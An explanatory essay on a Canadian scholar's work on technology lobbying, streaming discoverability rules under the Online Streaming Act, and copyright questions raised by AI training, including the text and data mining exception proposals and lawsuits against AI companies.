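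Bannerman drew on theories of "platform imperialism" to test whether the tech lobby was growing, and her interim finding was that it was not growing in quantity. She was more interested in the balance between groups. Among owners, foreign companies reinforced Canadian ones. Canadian user groups were nearly alone on their side, and in some years US platforms drowned them out.

Whether that is bad for users depends on whether Google is coded as one of their allies. Google presents itself as an ally, and on some questions it is. Both benefit, for instance, when the law does not require a platform to remove a video as soon as someone complains. If Google is grouped with users, their side gained a rich and persistent advocate. Bannerman codes platforms separately because their interests diverge from users' on other questions. Google built YouTube's private enforcement system, which lets a rights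 holder collect the advertising money from a video that contains its music, even if the person who made the video had a good fair dealing argument. A library association would object to that arrangement.

She listed the project's other weaknesses. Some organisations have not registered, some file copyright lobbying under another subject, and her coders may have misclassified entries. She also planned to interview groups that do not lobby.

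### Seven companies and the AI file

The Tech Lobby, a project that tracks technology companies' federal lobbying, took a wider view in its report for 2024. A summary titled *2024 Tech Lobby Annual Report*, on the website of the American Social Science Research Council, does not list an author. Bannerman's copyright slides include the project's web address, which connects her to the project but does not establish who wrote the report.

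It covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Disney, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix. Their total lobbying was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, with Amazon and Google doing the most. Lobbying of MPs, however, rose by 46%, and it shifted towards Conservatives. Taken together, these figures suggest that the companies changed whom they spoke to more than how much they spoke. The report links the shift towards legislators to the number of technology bills before Parliament. The Conservatives also led the national polls throughout 2024, so a company planning for the next government had an obvious reason to call on them. (The Liberals won in 2025.)

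The companies' AI-related lobbying covered Bill C-27, which would have rewritten privacy law for businesses and regulated some AI systems but died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. They also lobbied on the AI Compute Access Fund, a federal subsidy that helps smaller firms pay for computing power, and on copyright questions connected with the government's wider computing strategy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing power, so they were potential suppliers to firms using the fund as well as companies facing regulation.

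Contact reports include very little about what a meeting achieved, so a 46% rise in their number is weak evidence of greater influence. A fifteen-minute meeting with a backbencher and a two-hour meeting with a minister each count once. The monthly reports cover conversations arranged in advance, so a company can send a detailed email proposing new wording for a bill without adding to the count. A high count may even indicate weak influence, since a company that is getting its way has less reason to keep lobbying.

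The lobbying registry doesn't capture all the pressure that companies put on government. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay news publishers, as Bill C-18 required of large platforms. The block put more pressure on the government than meetings would have, but it generated no contact report. By contrast, lobbying in Ottawa could do little to stop the longer copyright term, which Bannerman lists among the losses in her lobbying study, because Canada had already agreed to it in a trade deal with the United States and Mexico.

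Comparisons with other lobbyists are missing too. According to the Social Science Research Council summary, traditional media companies and advocacy groups lobbied extensively on many of the same subjects. If broadcasters doubled their meetings in 2024, the technology companies' share of meetings may have fallen even as their own numbers rose.

The most practical problem is how lobbyists label their meetings. In 2024 they moved towards generic descriptions, and the top subjects included broadcasting, international trade, and justice and law enforcement. A meeting filed under "artificial intelligence" might have been about weakening Bill C-27, getting a share of the computing subsidy, or winning the right to train models on Canadian books without paying. Different people would want to respond in each case, but they couldn't tell from the entry that they should. The change also makes comparisons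 over time less reliable, because recorded lobbying on a bill may fall only because lobbyists stopped naming it. Labelling also limits Bannerman's copyright study, which starts from entries labelled "intellectual property" and so would have missed a company that argued about copyright and AI training under the heading of AI.

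## Policy arguments on recommendation algorithms and AI

Bannerman's writing on algorithms and AI is mostly advocacy, in the form of opinion articles, testimony to Parliament and a submission she signed with other scholars. It contains little data of her own, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning.

### Canadian content on Netflix and YouTube

Canadian radio and television stations have long had to carry a share of Canadian content. In November 2020 the government introduced Bill C-10, which would have brought streaming services under the Broadcasting Act that governs those stations. One of its aims was discoverability, or how easily users come across a given kind of content, such as Canadian content. The bill left the details to the federal broadcast regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). In Policy Options in May 2021, Bannerman wrote that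 the CRTC might order a Canadian row on Netflix's recommendation page, Canadian songs high on Spotify's main playlists, or a quota of Canadian recommendations.

Bannerman called this "the wrong place to start" regulating algorithms. Canadian law defines expression so broadly that parking a car in protest can count, and a recommendation at least conveys a company's commercial preferences. A rule that made every fifth "watch next" suggestion on YouTube Canadian would therefore limit expression, and the government would have to justify the limit. She doubted that it could, because the CRTC had not identified a pressing problem. People could already search for Canadian songs such as Anne Murray's "Snowbird", and some Canadians had found huge audiences online.

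The point about search is weak because search helps listeners who already know the song, while recommendations matter most to unknown singers. Bannerman accepted that artists depend on recommendations and that software trained on past viewing might drift towards foreign content, but she thought it unlikely that Canadians would disappear. She also suspected that established broadcasters would use the rules to protect their position, and that promoting official Canadian content would spread its poor record on diversity.

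She also suggested that platforms could be required to suppress recommendations of illegal content such as hate speech, explain how their systems work, report on gender and racial equity in their recommendations, or let users choose what the systems prioritize. Tax incentives could fund the promotion of Canadian work without changing the software.

Bill C-10 died when the 2021 election was called, and Bill C-11 replaced it. Bannerman (2022) testified on the new bill before the House heritage committee on 31 May and was more critical of the companies this time. "Platforms show us what they want to show us," she told MPs, adding that they want to keep people watching ads, handing over data and paying for subscriptions.

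She described three kinds of bias. A service may use an algorithm to predict how many viewers a film will attract, and a low prediction can keep the film out of the catalogue. Recommendation software then tends to favour films that are already popular, which she said could be unfair to Canadian content. The software can also amplify its users' prejudices. If some viewers avoid films directed by women, it learns to show fewer of them, and that bias can spread through the system.

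In 2021 she treated the disadvantage to Canadian content as speculative, but in 2022 she described a mechanism for it, while noting that the research was at an early stage. She still doubted that the CRTC should intervene in the algorithms and still wanted disclosure, but she now proposed specific wording. She asked MPs to list discoverability data among the information the CRTC could demand and to let the CRTC require companies to collect it, since companies cannot disclose data they have not collected. She also opposed an amendment Netflix had proposed to Bill C-10 that would have let a company block disclosure.

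### Would forced promotion help?

Bannerman told the committee that promoting some content could mean demoting other content. YouTube and some Canadian video makers feared, more specifically, that promotion would hurt the people it was meant to help. Suppose 5% of the people who see a Toronto cooking channel's videos in their recommendations click on them. To meet a quota, YouTube shows the videos to 100,000 Canadians who mostly watch hockey, and only 1% click. If the software treats the lower rate as evidence that the videos are dull, it may recommend them less in other countries too, where many Canadian channels have most of their audience.

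The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on whether YouTube chooses to count the mandated recommendations in the figures it uses for ranking. Outsiders could not easily tell, which is a good argument for the data Bannerman wanted. The fear also applies less to a service like Netflix, which pays for its catalogue and does not rely on thousands of amateurs competing for clicks.

Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, took the opposing view of the bill. He told senators that the dispute was about who should set the course for Canadian culture, according to The Wire Report's *Unregulated algorithms is “privatized discoverability regulations” not consumer choice, Senate hears*. On this view, private companies already write discoverability rules.

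In her testimony, Bannerman accepted most of that premise. If Netflix ranks films to suit itself, leaving it unregulated is not neutral. But a regulator would not necessarily rank them better, and she wanted evidence of harm before anyone tried. Her position is the more careful one, but gathering evidence takes years, and the companies' own rules stay in force meanwhile.

### The rules in 2026

Bill C-11 became the Online Streaming Act in April 2023. Under the Act, streaming services should clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming. The CRTC cannot require a specific algorithm or source code, but it can ask for results that a company could reach only by changing its software.

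The CRTC (2026) published its discoverability framework on 21 May 2026, after a three-week hearing and 135 written submissions. Under the framework, content is discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who are not looking for it. The commission decided that standard requirements or targets would be premature because the industry has no accepted way to measure visibility. Each service will instead propose its own commitments, which the CRTC will turn into binding conditions after another consultation. The law firm Cassels noted that the decision imposes no immediate obligations.

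Much of this resembles what Bannerman asked for in 2022. Services will have to establish baseline figures, which could include how often they display Canadian titles and how often people click on them. The CRTC plans its first review after three years of measurement and reporting, so it probably won't happen before 2030. However, the framework is narrower than her proposal. It measures how Canadian and Indigenous content performs, but she also wanted the CRTC to watch for biases that affect other Canadian values, so that civil society groups could act on them.

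Her 2021 worry about established broadcasters also looks reasonable now. The framework's examples of good practice include giving Canadian services a share of prominent advertising space and good positions in program guides. Under the framework, however, services should not confine Canadian work to a separate row, which was the first option on her 2021 list.

The United States has made the rules a trade issue, and they played a role in ending trade talks in August 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). The CRTC said it would continue, but had not settled the dates. There is a separate dispute over what streamers must pay towards Canadian productions. In June, the government moved to block new funding rules. In October, while it was still drafting instructions to the CRTC, Liberal MPs promised that large American streamers would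 still have to contribute (Legree, 2026, *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*).

*The Algorithmic Distribution of News* (2022), a collection that Bannerman edited with the Australian media scholar James Meese, examines policy responses to recommendation algorithms in journalism. News is harder to regulate than film in one respect, because a social network can drop news altogether, as Meta did in Canada in 2023, while a film service needs films.

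### Why training an AI model raises a copyright question

Bannerman came to AI training through the narrower issue of whether researchers may copy works to analyse them by computer. Text and data mining (TDM) is computer analysis of large collections of works or data, and it includes the copying done to train AI models. In 2017, she regretted that a modest exception for TDM had disappeared from WIPO talks. As she quoted it, the exception covered only lawfully obtained works and non-profit scientific research, and required researchers to credit their sources where feasible.

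To train a language model, a developer first downloads a very large number of documents to its own servers. Software then removes duplicates and junk and splits the text into short pieces. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly more accurate. The finished model consists of those numbers and does not store the documents as files, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

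The clearest copyright problem comes at the start, because downloading an article copies it, and the Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to reproduce a work or any substantial part of it. The act exempts some temporary copies that are essential to a technical process, but a collection that a developer keeps for months and reuses would be hard to fit within that exception.

The developer would probably turn to fair dealing. Research is one of the listed purposes, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that research can be commercial. In the same decision, the Court listed six factors for assessing fairness: the purpose, how the copies were handled, how much was copied, the alternatives, the nature of the work, and the effect on the original.

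If a company copies a newspaper's entire online archive to train a chatbot, its profit motive counts somewhat against it, as does keeping the copies. Copying whole articles also seems to count against it, though in 2004 the Court accepted that a library could sometimes copy a whole article for a lawyer. The newspaper can argue that other text was free to use, but not that it would have sold a licence, because the Court said that the availability of a licence is irrelevant.

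The effect on the newspaper may matter most. A chatbot that explains yesterday's council meeting could draw readers away from the paper, while a translation program trained on the same articles probably would not. A court could therefore rule differently on the two products.

### What fourteen scholars proposed

In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Bannerman and 13 other scholars of intellectual property responded to a government consultation on AI and copyright. Law professor Carys Craig led the group, which included Myra Tawfik, Bannerman's ally in the argument over users' rights. The submission by Craig, Amani and colleagues presents the signatories' shared opinion, so it is fair to say Bannerman endorsed it, but it is unclear which parts she wrote.

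The group wanted Parliament to state that text and data mining does not infringe copyright. The exception would apply to everyone, for commercial and non-commercial purposes, and would let people keep and share the copies. It was much wider than the non-profit exception Bannerman had supported in 2017.

Contracts could not override the exception, and this may be the most useful part for libraries. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL, 2023) explained that its members license electronic journals on terms they mostly can't negotiate, and that those terms may prohibit text and data mining (TDM).

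The scholars also proposed making the list of fair dealing purposes open-ended. At present, a use that serves none of the listed purposes does not qualify, however fair it is. They would add "such as" before the list, so that the purposes became examples, and would name TDM among them. An open list would help with uses that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a specific exception would make TDM lawful without any inquiry into fairness.

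Finally, they wanted the act to state that an author is a human being. Anything a machine produced without a human author would be in the public domain, and Parliament would not create a new right to cover it.

CARL endorsed the submission during a second consultation in late 2023. It added that copyright owners should not be able to opt their works out of training sets, and that people should be allowed to break digital locks for lawful uses. It cited Japan, Singapore, Britain and the European Union, which already had TDM exceptions. Japan's exception is broad, but Britain's covers only non-commercial research, and in the EU owners can opt out of commercial mining. CARL was inconsistent about timing, because it asked for a new exception but said elsewhere that courts should consider the issues before Parliament changes the scope of TDM.

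### The case for permission

Access Copyright, which sells licences on behalf of Canadian authors and publishers, opposed any exception for AI training. In its submission to the federal industry department's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it argues that training involves copying whole works or substantial parts, that fair dealing does not cover this, and that developers need a licence. A market in such licences already exists, and Access Copyright expects an exception to shrink or destroy it. It cites the addition of education to fair dealing in 2012 as a warning, saying the change has cost its affiliates $200 million in royalties.

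It also argues that developers should disclose which works they trained on. An author who sues has to show that the company copied her book, and the evidence is on the company's servers. This is a strong argument whatever one thinks about copyright exceptions, since even a generous exception has limits that someone must be able to enforce. The 2021 group's recommendations don't include this duty, which is a little surprising given how often Bannerman has called for platforms to open their systems to outsiders. CARL opposed putting record-keeping rules in the Copyright Act.

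The two camps agree on authorship. Access Copyright also thinks that only humans can hold copyright in what they create, and that a work made with AI qualifies only if a person contributed significantly to it. It will be hard to decide how much contribution is enough.

The main disagreement is about money and power, and asking who benefits, as Bannerman usually does, does not settle it. Access Copyright warns that generative AI could let a few mostly foreign platforms control culture from creation to distribution. A right to train AI on copyrighted works without paying would give those firms valuable material. But a licensing requirement could also entrench them, because Google can afford to license millions of articles, while a university laboratory or a small Canadian company cannot.

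The case for an exception is strongest for research, which produces findings about the texts that do not compete with them. It is weaker for a commercial chatbot that gives people information they used to get from newspapers. Such competition was mostly hypothetical in 2021, and the group's proposal does not account for it. An exception that covered all research, but left competing products to the fairness test, would keep most of what the scholars wanted with less harm to authors.

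### Courts are moving faster than Parliament

None of this has become law. The government's summary of the second consultation, ISED's *Consultation on copyright in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (February 2025), covered training, authorship and liability for infringing output. The 50-page national AI strategy of June 2026 does not use the word "copyright", although the AI minister had promised to address it. Global News reported the government's response in *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*.

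The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* that these groups had asked the government to state its position on copyright. In March 2026, however, a witness told the House of Commons industry committee (2026) that copyright reform for language models was premature and that Canada should consider a text and data mining (TDM) exception. Disclosure of training data may have better prospects than either side's main demand. A federal consultation on AI transparency closed in September, and Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, asked for a law requiring transparency about the works in training data.

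A group of news organisations that includes Torstar, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI in Ontario for training ChatGPT on their articles. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court, but the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on 13 November 2026, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the plaintiffs. The ruling concerns only where the case can be heard.

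VerticalScope filed a separate claim against OpenAI in May. Mach (2026), in *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*, described it as only the second known Canadian copyright suit against the company outside class actions. In October, four of the news publishers sued Anthropic over its Claude models (Karadeglija, 2026, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*). No Canadian court appears to have decided whether training a model is fair dealing. If a court decides one of these cases before Parliament acts, it will apply the closed list of purposes that the 2021 group wanted to open.

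### Bannerman and laws about AI itself

Canada has no general AI statute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died with Bill C-27, as Teresa Scassa, another of the 14 signatories, reminded MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca. The 2026 "AI for All" strategy does not revive it, and Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026), in *Canada’s ‘AI for All’ strategy chooses flexibility over rules*, expect no equivalent in the near term. The government introduced a privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026. Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, reports that privacy reform and AI rules were still before Parliament in late October. He doubts that C-36 will make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.

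Bannerman does not appear to have commented publicly on the failed AI act or the 2026 strategy. It is unclear whether she has commented on C-36, AI safety or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and her arguments about Netflix and data mining are a poor basis for guessing her views. Her known remarks on AI concern existing uses, such as inferring voters' political views, apart from a mention of unspecified "provisions on AI" in her 2026 post on middle powers.
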